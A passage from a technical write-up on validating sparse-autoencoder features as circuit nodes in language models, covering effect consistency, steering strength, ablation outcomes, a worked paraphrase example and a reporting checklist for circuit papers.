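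In Pythia-70M, features in more crowded parts of the dictionary tended to have less steady effects (rank correlation −0.36). Lim and colleagues had found that crowded features in the same model were more likely to reappear after retraining. Choosing features that survive retraining may therefore favour those with less steady effects, although the two studies used different SAEs. Crowding can also make a feature more powerful. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a crowded feature changed whether the model refused a request at a much lower steering strength than an isolated feature did.

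Hoang and colleagues found that only 3 of 239 features changed the logits in one consistent direction, even though they had selected all 239 for being active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The proportion was no higher among features related to a city's country, at 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in three SAEs.

For a circuit, though, this kind of inconsistency may be harmless. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2 on two prompts, but the answer is "apple" on one and "car" on the other. The two logit changes have a cosine of 0, even though the feature supports the correct answer equally on both prompts. A circuit paper should therefore measure how steady a feature's effect is on the task's own metric, such as the correct token's logit minus the wrong one's. Consistency across all the logits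 matters more for steering the model with one fixed vector.

Effects can also change with the strength of the edit. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from Llama Scope. Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. With a feature for coffee and health, the model chose coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. These are selected examples with one sampled output for each strength, so the switch to soccer may have been chance. Even so, they are a reason not to test a circuit at a single high strength, far from the feature's normal activation.

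Interventions can also correct a feature's label. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it on a prompt about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead. The feature's effect was closer to the tokens it was active on than to its label.

### Four possible results

Here a feature is "stable" if it passed a threshold, set in advance, on prompts not used to select it. A feature "has an effect" if ablating it where it is active changes the task's metric more than ablating matched random features does.

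| | Has an effect | Has no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Keep it as a node and test its connections | Treat it as a marker of the task, and ablate it together with related features before dropping it |
| Unstable | Keep it for the wordings where it is active, and look for what replaces it | Leave it out, but don't conclude that the model lacks the concept |

Even when a stable feature has an effect, researchers still need to test how it connects to other features. If the proposed circuit runs from feature A through feature B to the answer, ablating A should weaken B, and restoring B should recover some of the lost performance. Without that evidence, researchers may know that both features matter, but they haven't shown that A affects the answer through B.

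A stable feature with no clear effect may still be useful for monitoring. The classifiers that Mei and Ma repaired by resetting feature activations show that a feature can help predict something even if no one has tested whether the model uses it. Before removing the feature from the circuit, the researcher should ablate it together with features that respond to the same prompts, to rule out the possibility that they compensate for its loss.

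An unstable feature that has an effect belongs in the circuit for some wordings of the prompt. For wordings where it is missing from the circuit, the researcher should find out whether another feature replaces it, its score falls just below the cutoff, or the model computes the answer differently.

An unstable feature may show no clear effect because the sample is too small. If it was active on only three of 20 paraphrases, there are only three measurements of its effect, so it is fairer to call it "not tested well enough" than "not causal".

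### A feature active on 11 of 20 paraphrases

Suppose a feature is active on 11 of 20 paraphrases of a request. Ablating it lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.8 on average when it is active, and by nothing on the other nine. The average over all 20 is

$$\frac{11 \times 0.8 + 9 \times 0}{20} = 0.44 .$$

The 0.8 is evidence that the feature contributes to the answer when it is active. The 0.44 estimates how much ablating the feature would reduce the logit on average across requests worded like these 20. It is lower because the feature is inactive on almost half the paraphrases, so reporting it alone would make the feature seem weak where it is active. Reporting only the 0.8 would hide how often the feature is inactive.

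The claim holds for 11 of the 20 paraphrases. If the paraphrases are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%, so the feature would fail a pass mark of 80%. However, all 20 are versions of one request, so they are weak evidence about other requests.

The average drop of 0.8 needs checking too. It could come from an effect of 0.8 on all 11 paraphrases, or from an effect of 1.76 on five and none on the other six. Matched random features might also lower the logit by 0.1, which would leave 0.7 specific to this feature.

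Next, the researcher looks at the nine paraphrases where the feature was inactive. Suppose a second feature is active on six of them and ablating it there lowers the logit by 0.7. If the second feature is inactive on the original 11, the two features together cover 17 of the 20 paraphrases. Ablating whichever one is active has an average effect of

$$\frac{11 \times 0.8 + 6 \times 0.7}{20} = 0.65 .$$

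This would support treating them as one node with two forms, if they also affect the same later features and the pattern holds on new paraphrases. The other three paraphrases need a separate trace. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that the first feature contributes to the answer on some wordings of this request, but not that the model always uses it.

### What a circuit paper should report

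- The SAE, layer and token for each node, with the rule for choosing the token.
- The kinds of rewording tested, how often each node was active, and how often all of them were active together.
- The edit, including the replacement value, whether it kept the reconstruction error, and the result of a null edit.
- The average effect where the feature was active and the average over all prompts, with confidence intervals and any reversals of sign.
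- The size of the edit in the residual stream, and the effect of matched random features.
- The result of ablating related features together, especially where single ablations did nothing.
- Whether a second SAE gave the same nodes, or at least groups of features with the same effect.
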